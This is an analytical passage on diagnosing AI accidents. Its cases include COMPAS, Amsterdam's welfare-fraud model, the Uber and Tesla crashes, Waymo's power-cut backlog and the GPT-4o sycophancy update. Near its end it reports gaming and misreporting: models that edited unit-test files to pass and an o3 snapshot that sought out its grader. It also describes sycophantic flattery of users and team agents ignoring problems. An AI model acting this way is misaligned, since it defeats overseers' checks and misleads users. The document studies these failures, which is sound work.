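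### What arrest records leave out

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used arrests to measure reoffending, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of ProPublica's "false positives" may therefore have committed another crime without getting caught. Northpointe's defence has the same weakness, since a score can be calibrated for arrests but not for crimes.

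If police miss a larger share of crimes by White people, arrest records exaggerate the difference in base rates. This probably happens with drug crimes. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. But the bias doesn't always run this way. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines police records of violent crime from 16 states. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested for assault and robbery, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. For murder and rape, arrest rates were similar. These records cover only crimes that police knew about, so they can't settle which way arrest data are biased.

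When no second measure exists, an investigator can still calculate how much label bias would overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but missed some White reoffenders. If the missing reoffenders made up 4% of White defendants, COMPAS might no longer pass a standard test of calibration by race. At 7%, it would probably fail regardless of how their scores were distributed.

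They also tested whether unequal offending alone explains the error gap. If 12% of White defendants had reoffended unnoticed, the two groups' true rates would be equal. In that case, the researchers' formulas, applied to ProPublica's counts, give White defendants a false-positive rate between 5% and 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and a false-negative rate between 37% and 60%, compared with 28%. Equal offending would therefore not have made the error rates equal at this threshold, and in most of the scenarios the researchers considered, the gaps were larger than those observed.

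Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Using causal methods, they find racial bias in the COMPAS dataset and report that common prediction models make it worse. They also argue that when the label is biased, a loss of accuracy against that label is a poor measure of what is lost by making a model fairer. The last point seems right, because a fairer model might predict arrests less well but crimes better. Showing that it does would require a reliable record of crimes, which they acknowledge does not exist.

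COMPAS therefore doesn't look like a robustness failure on race. Its label is a doubtful proxy for reoffending, and courts chose how to use the scores. Arrest data alone can't show how much of the difference in base rates is real.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before using a model on the public. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused almost 35,000 parents. The scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. The main account of Amsterdam's project is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came from a joint investigation by three news organisations. One of them, Lighthouse Reports, published a technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare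 fraud algorithm*.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. An investigation may also delay payments. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications among them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

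The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An investigator then checked whether the flag was justified, a second carried out any full investigation and a third employee made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms).

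The city's privacy officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the plan. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate.

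#### The choice of a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false-positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who did not merit investigation (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
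| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false-discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the last, a conflict like the one in the COMPAS dispute. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled as meriting investigation. With base rates that far apart, no adjustment could have equalised every measure.

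The city chose to equalise the false-positive share, the percentage of all applicants in each group who are wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't treat innocent applicants equally. If the share were 15% in each group, an innocent applicant would have a 28% chance of being wrongly flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if not, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants are innocent. An investigator should record a choice like this as policy, along with who made it and why.

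#### From the first test to the live pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they automate a decision, and found that it was in the opposite direction to the system's.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and a faulty application. In testing, the gap between the two groups' false-positive shares almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

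In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding faulty applications, and had a new set of biases.

| Who was screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch (30% more likely), and non-Western (almost twice as likely as Western) | Men (14% more likely) |
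| Reweighted model, in testing | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more likely) |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

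### Which parts of Smart Check failed, and how

The excess of flags was a robustness failure, because the city had stated in its documents that it wanted fewer investigations and the model produced more. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and the mix of cases in the training data may explain why. More than half of those past cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. If the true rate in use was also 7%, and faulty and sound applications otherwise looked as they did in training, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. This is a distribution shift in which *P*(*y*) changes, and raising the threshold would have been an easy fix.

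The reversal on nationality also counts as a robustness failure, because the city required equal false-positive shares and the model met that requirement in testing but not in use. The cause is less clear, since the applicants may have changed after the test period or the reweighting may have overcorrected. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the results for both versions of the model on the pilot data, so readers can check whether the original version shows the same reversal. If it does, the reweighting was not the cause.

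Chance may have played a part too. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 26 more women than men wrongly flagged. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. Groot Wassink could still reasonably stop the pilot, since the city had promised to show that the model was fair and had been unable to do so. But an investigator should be slower to conclude that the model had acquired a lasting bias against women.

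The specification had two other problems. The label recorded whether city staff had judged a past case worth investigating, and the city admitted that these judgements were subjective. If staff had been harsher on some groups, even a model that predicted the label perfectly would have repeated their bias. The bias tests might not have revealed this because they also relied on staff judgements. Reweighting changes how much each past judgement counts but doesn't correct any of them. To test the label, the city could have asked several reviewers to judge a random sample of applications, including unflagged ones, without seeing names or nationalities.

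The harm to parents arose because nobody had required equal treatment for them or tested for it, so the model could meet its written fairness requirement and still burden them more. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair results for migrant women. But testing every combination of traits isn't practical with 1,600 applications, because many groups would contain only a handful of people.

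The Participation Council objected to the city using an algorithm to screen every applicant when so few commit fraud. That objection would have applied even if the model had worked perfectly, because it raised a policy question that bias tests can't settle.

### Whether bias is a malfunction

Hoffmann uses COMPAS as her leading example of an "AI failure", alongside the software errors in Arkansas. Chouldechova attributes the same unequal error rates to using a score that was equally reliable for both groups when the groups had different rates of arrest. On her account, the score worked as built, much like the hospital algorithm that predicted cost accurately.

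Hoffmann has good reason to classify biased output as a failure. A defendant who gets a high score and never reoffends has received a wrong prediction, even if the score is calibrated on average. Developers and deployers generally don't expect biased output, so to them it resembles other malfunctions. Calling it a failure also makes them responsible for testing for it and letting people challenge the result, whatever the technical cause.

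The case against calling the unequal outcome a failure is that the word suggests the wrong repair. An engineer who hears that COMPAS failed may try to predict arrests more accurately, which would reduce the unequal errors but do nothing about bias in the arrests. The word can also draw attention away from the people who chose the label, the threshold and the penalty. A calibrated score in a harsh bail system would also fit Hoffmann's category of integration harm, and she accepts that one incident can involve several mechanisms.

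How biased output is classified also affects statistics. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly chosen incidents to AI failures, a category that includes all biased output. The figure therefore doesn't separate systems that malfunctioned from those that correctly carried out a flawed task. An accident report should name the cause of the bias, or say "cause not established" when the evidence is insufficient, as with COMPAS.

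### Harm from accurate predictions

Some people would say that a system has harmed nobody if its predictions are accurate and its label is sound. If one group actually misses more court dates, for example, the score only reflects that fact, and the remedy is to change whatever makes the group's circumstances worse. Blaming the model could lead a court to discard useful information.

But people can be harmed by how others use an accurate prediction. Suppose a score correctly identifies defendants who are likely to miss court because they have no car. If a judge uses the score to jail them, they may lose their jobs and become poorer. Using it to offer them a lift to court would instead reduce the inequality. Chouldechova argues more generally that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that a score can satisfy a fairness criterion and still have an unequal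 impact.

It therefore makes sense to count perpetuated inequality as harm when using the system leaves a disadvantaged group worse off than a realistic alternative would. If the people responsible didn't intend this, it is an accident, and the fault lies in the task or the policy rather than in the accuracy of the predictions. It may or may not also be unlawful discrimination.

The alternative has to be one that people could have used, and the investigator should measure its results too. In Amsterdam the obvious alternative was to rely on caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, because that process has its own biases.

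## Looking for causes outside the model

Amsterdam's Smart Check was one step in a process that also involved caseworkers, investigators and the officials who approved it. Most deployed AI is part of such a process, and an accident can start in any of the parts or in how they interact. Anyone investigating an accident therefore has to examine the rest of the process as well as the model and its task.

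### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

System safety is the engineering field that studies accidents at the level of whole systems. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that reliability and safety are different properties. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant may produce chemicals very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. The two properties can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure.

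NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 although, on Leveson's account, no part of it had failed. As the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software was required to treat such a signal as a sign that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines and the craft crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. It was also a specification failure in the software, which met requirements that were wrong for the craft as a whole. Someone who checked the legs and the software separately, each against its own requirements, would have found nothing wrong.

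In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that she has examined hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years and found none caused by a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Her experience is mainly with safety-critical systems, whose makers generally check their code carefully. The coding errors in Arkansas's home-care formula suggest that other organisations are less careful. A trained model can also fail to meet an undisputed requirement, such as detecting pedestrians.

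### A hazard analysis, step by step

Leveson's method for finding dangerous interactions in advance is called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). A related method, CAST, starts from an accident that has happened. Both assume that accidents come from inadequate control of a system, whether or not anything broke. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. These can be illustrated with an invented hospital that uses a model to warn nurses that a patient may have sepsis.

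The analyst first lists the losses, meaning anything the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Here one loss is a patient's death or lasting injury. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Two examples are "a patient with sepsis goes untreated for more than three hours" and "nurses are too busy with alerts to reach other urgent patients". "The model misses a case" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who listed it as a hazard might never consider other causes. For each hazard, the analyst then writes a safety constraint that rules it out, such as "staff treat every patient with sepsis within three hours". Constraints can conflict. For example, train doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency.

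The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback they get. The model alerts a nurse, who examines the patient and calls a doctor, who orders antibiotics. Test results and vital signs return through the patient's electronic record. Above them, managers set the alert threshold and the number of nurses, and a vendor updates the model. The drawing may already reveal a problem, such as the vendor having no way to learn about missed cases.

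In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, which they say cover every possibility. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. This table applies both steps to the action "show an alert".

| How the action can be unsafe | In the hospital | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | No alert for a patient with sepsis | The model misses the case, or managers copied another hospital's threshold |
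| Taking it creates a hazard | A false alert calls a nurse away from a patient in danger | The threshold is too low for the number of nurses |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alert appears hours after the first signs | Test results reach the record late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The alert disappears before anyone has acted | The software clears alerts when a nurse logs out |

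A correct action can also fail to have its intended effect. For example, a nurse who has seen 30 false alarms that day may ignore an alert that is correct and on time.

Leveson writes in her column that unsafe control most often happens because the controller, whether a person or a computer, has a wrong model of the process. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this to AI. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. People who work with an AI system also need a model of how that system behaves. A nurse who assumes that a patient without an alert doesn't have sepsis misunderstands the system, because the first version of Epic's model missed two-thirds of the cases in Michigan.

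STPA is a worst-case analysis and doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. That suits a designer who wants to prevent every failure, but an investigator also has to find out which ones happened.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

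| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
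| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, and predicted that she would stay still or follow a lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to take over. By the time the pause ended, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

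The car's radar detected her from about 350 feet away, so it would be misleading to say that the car failed to detect her. If the requirement was to recognise pedestrians, the changing labels were a robustness failure. The design specification also had a gap, because it made no provision for jaywalkers. The car delayed braking as Uber had specified.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than any of these, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her from watching the road and the system. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

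The agency also listed contributing factors, most of which concerned Uber. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. It rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator, and it had no safety division. It had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. It trained operators to handle jaywalkers but had not prepared its software for them. The NTSB traced Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs.

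*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) overstates the NTSB's finding by saying that the agency declared the safety culture the official cause. The NTSB listed it as a contributing factor. Leveson considers such rankings largely arbitrary, since an investigator can always stop tracing causes sooner or later than someone else would. In 1994, American forces shot down two of their own helicopters over Iraq. According to the official report, the helicopter pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency. According to an independent account, which goes one step further back, their commander had exempted helicopters from the rule.

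### The Tesla deaths in Florida

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers an earlier death. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, while Autopilot was controlling its steering and speed. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

Dobbe cites the NTSB's finding that the system could not recognise a truck crossing in front of the car, and that Tesla had not designed it to. If so, what sounds like a robustness failure was a system meeting its design specification, and the fault lay in letting people use it where trucks cross the road. A driver who had read the word "Autopilot" may have expected more, so the classification again depends on which document we use as the standard.

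The NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. The car's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The agency asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention.

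In 2019 another Tesla driver died in much the same way at Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again named the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation as causes. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. Such a restriction is a practical remedy for a system with known blind spots, and it doesn't require improving what the camera can detect.

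### People as a safety check

Both companies relied on a person to catch the software's errors, and the NTSB concludes from decades of research that people are very poor at this. People also notice failures less often when failures are rare, so a better model can improve safety less than its error rate suggests. If a system makes 100 errors and its operator catches 80 of them, 20 get through. If an improved version makes 50 errors but the operator, now less alert, catches only 30 of them, the number that get through is still 20.

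Checking can fail even when reviewers pay attention. In 2014 a British television programme exposed cheating in English tests for visa applicants. The company that ran the tests used voice recognition to look for stand-ins who had taken tests under several names. It marked 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed more than half. The UK's National Audit Office examined the affair in *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

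How strongly the reviewers' agreement supports the software depends on how often they would have confirmed a false match. Suppose reviewers confirm 60% of all flagged recordings and 95% of the true matches among them. If they also confirm 20% of the false matches, about 53% of the flags are correct, but if they confirm 50% of the false matches, only about 22% are. The overall confirmation rate is the same in both cases, so an investigator can't use it alone to distinguish them.

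To find out, an investigator can mix in pairs of recordings known to come from different people and hide the software's verdict from the reviewers. This also shows whether knowing the verdict affects their judgement. The 97% figure was a reason to run such a test before anyone lost a visa, because it meant that either nearly every candidate was rightly suspected or the checking was far too sensitive.

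### Working parts that combine badly

The checks can become a hazard if too many cases need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

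Delays can build quickly. If 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer, they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes. The assistants are working as fast as before, and each request is justified. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

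The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company. An outside investigator would want to know when each car sent its request and when it received an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Whether this makes the cars safer depends on how often the assistants prevented mistakes. In Austin, one assistant caused a mistake by giving the wrong answer about a school bus.

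AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also act less safely in teams than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied this on software and consulting tasks and found that much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Leveson and Thomas had warned of the same problem in 2018, for any system where several controllers manage one process and none has authority over the others.

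Agents can also do harm by serving their own users well. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which people shared resources. The group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody.

A standard argument from economics would explain such a result. Suppose ten people share a resource, and taking one more unit gives the taker a gain of 1 but causes the group a loss of 3, spread evenly. The taker gains 1 and loses only 0.3, so an agent that serves only that person will take the unit. An agent that serves all ten will leave it, because the total loss is larger than the gain. If each person has a separate agent and every agent takes a unit, each person gains 1 and loses 3. Every agent has met its specification, and testing any one of them alone would reveal no fault. As with Chicago's gunfire detector, the investigator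 has to measure what happens to everyone who shares the resource.

### A disputed case: the strike on Minab

Sometimes people dispute which part of the system caused the harm. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. It had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The strike on the school counts as an accident only if the people who ordered it did not know they were hitting a school.

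Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

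These accounts can all be true. If an old record still listed the building as military, the software could have passed that record on as designed, and Palantir's statement would be correct. The fault would then lie in how people maintained and checked the records. If the software had current images and still identified the school as a military target, that would be a robustness failure. Amodei's point that a human decides doesn't settle where the fault lies, because a person who sees only an outdated record has little chance of correcting it.

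The pace is concerning, since 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. But many people may have been working in parallel, and some targets may have been chosen long before, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Investigators cannot establish the cause until they have records showing who or what first proposed the target, how old the images were, what the approving officer saw, and who received the warnings.

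### Whether sorting by technical fault misleads

Raji and Dobbe argue that the usual categories of AI accident direct attention to the wrong place. They compared categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real cases, including the Uber and Tesla deaths. They write that both products were in effect being tested in public, so people should have expected the technology to fail. In their view, the failure of the safety measures around it needed explaining instead. They conclude that investigators rarely attribute such accidents to a technical malfunction.

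*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It argues that good results on tests of accuracy, bias or robustness are necessary, but that they cover one component and cannot establish that the system around it is safe. A company that sees every accident as a fault in the model will tend to respond with another technical component, such as a filter, and leave its deadlines and incentives unchanged. Kroll and colleagues also warn against blaming the nearest person. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide, and the paper describes her as a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they could only partly control. The NTSB's reports do not assign legal responsibility, which is a separate question from cause.

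Raji and Dobbe's criticism is a good reason to look beyond the model, but it doesn't show that model-level diagnosis is mistaken. They discuss only a few cases, and one of them supports examining the model. IBM's Watson cancer adviser learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. That is largely a problem with the training data, which an investigator would find by examining the model's task and inputs.

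The Uber investigation also depended on technical detail. The NTSB knew that the software discarded past positions and held back braking, so it could check whether Uber had changed both. It concluded that some of the changes could have affected the outcome. A better safety culture might have led someone to find these faults earlier, but an engineer would still have had to fix them.

Leveson's own examples show what can happen when investigators leave out a technical cause. In response to earlier incidents, Airbus issued a modification for the A300's flight-control computers. Nobody had labelled the computer problem a cause of those incidents, so the modification was recommended rather than mandatory. China Airlines put it off, and in 1994 one of its A300s crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people.

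Organisational explanations also have a weakness, which Kroll and colleagues partly acknowledge when they write that the preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news, are widespread in the technology industry. If most companies have them, finding them at a company after an accident does little to explain why the accident happened there. The investigator needs the same kind of evidence as for an omission in an objective: a specific decision that would have been different without the organisational problem, and that would have changed the result. "Poor culture" alone doesn't meet that test, but Uber's removal of the second operator meets it fairly well.

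A report on the Tempe crash could list the changing labels, the braking rule, the single operator and the unwatched video as separate causes, and assess how strong the evidence is that changing each one would have saved the woman. Kroll and colleagues say they don't dismiss technical work, so they might well accept such a report.

### Whether STPA works for AI

STPA comes from fields such as aviation, where engineers can generally state what each controller should do and why. A trained model is harder to describe because its representation of the world is spread across its parameters, so an analyst can't just read it to find the mistake. Dobbe notes that building safety constraints into a model's training is notoriously hard, and recommends also enforcing them outside the model, for example with a fail-safe or a limit on where people may use it.

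Some harms are also awkward to express as hazards in STPA. Someone can check at any moment whether two aircraft are too close, but it takes many cases to show that a system wrongly flags more women than men. To write that pattern as a hazard, an analyst has to choose the comparison, the period and the fairness measure, because STPA doesn't provide them.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted the method by adding prompts about ways AI can go wrong as a controller or as the thing being controlled. They tried it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their work covers a simple system in operation, and they say it does not yet fully address multiple agents, systems that modify themselves or systems with no single controller. They leave open whether it could apply to AI with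 general human-level abilities.

A worked example by a method's own designers shows that people can carry out the analysis, but not that it finds hazards other methods miss. A better test would use past accidents. For each accident, one team would apply STPA to documents written beforehand, without knowing what happened, while another used a conventional search for component failures. Comparing their lists with the investigators' findings would show which method had identified the causes and how many false leads each produced.

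## Diagnosing failures of language models and AI agents

An investigator can judge a language model against at least three specifications: the developer's rules for its behaviour, the training rewards that favour some replies over others, and the user's instruction. A model can meet one of these and fail another.

| Specification | Where to find it | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The developer's published document and the system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation) | The rules conflict, or training hasn't taught the model to follow them |
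| Training reward | The developer's training records | The reward favours something nobody wanted |
| User's instruction | The conversation log | The user leaves out a limit that seemed obvious |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models depart from its written rules. Each suggests a different diagnosis:

- Training may lag behind the document, which generally describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. The developer may never have trained the model on the rule, so the investigator should compare dates.
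- Training may accidentally teach behaviour that the rules forbid. This is a specification failure if the reward favoured that behaviour.
- Training can't cover every situation that comes up in use. A failure in an unfamiliar situation is usually a robustness failure caused by distribution shift.
- The model may have given the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. This is goal misgeneralisation.

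OpenAI also notes that its document describes the model rather than the whole product, which includes features such as memory. A replay that leaves out the user's stored memories or the system prompt therefore tests a different system.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour could affect mental health, but its account doesn't identify anyone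 the update harmed.

#### What the reward favoured

In this stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

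This could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9 respectively.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight on users' ratings exceeds about 43%, even though neither signal has changed. Each signal may be useful alone. For instance, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

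OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later account, OpenAI adds that newer data and changes to how the model used memory may also have contributed. The company could separate these causes by retraining the model with one change removed at a time and measuring sycophancy in each version, much as Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the hospital algorithm on different labels. It could also run a check that requires no retraining, scoring pairs of candid and flattering replies with the rewards used before and after the update. If only the later reward scores the flattering replies higher, that is good evidence that the reward caused the change.

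#### What the tests missed

The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

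The user trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal also used. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. The hospital industry had made the same mistake when it judged its algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Having independent reviewers compare the replies with the written rules would have been a better test.

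#### Which kind of failure it was

The updated model violated the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, but it probably succeeded by the standard of its reward, because training had made it more likely to write replies that scored well.

The most useful main diagnosis is a specification failure in the reward. The written rule already expressed what OpenAI wanted, so rewriting it would not have helped, and training the model harder on the same reward could have made it more sycophantic. Recording only that the model broke its rules would have missed the fault in the reward. If the April reward turned out to score candid replies higher than sycophantic ones, the diagnosis would change to a robustness failure, because the model would have failed to learn the behavior that was rewarded.

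### Reward hacking

GPT-4o's users gave high ratings to replies they liked, so the reward at least measured a real preference. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of scoring it. Models have many opportunities to do this in programming because developers often grade code automatically with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results.

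*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on coding tasks. Each model's reward depended only on whether its solution passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The paper also examines snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In up to a third of runs on tasks designed to reveal this kind of behaviour, the model searched for or opened the program that would grade it.

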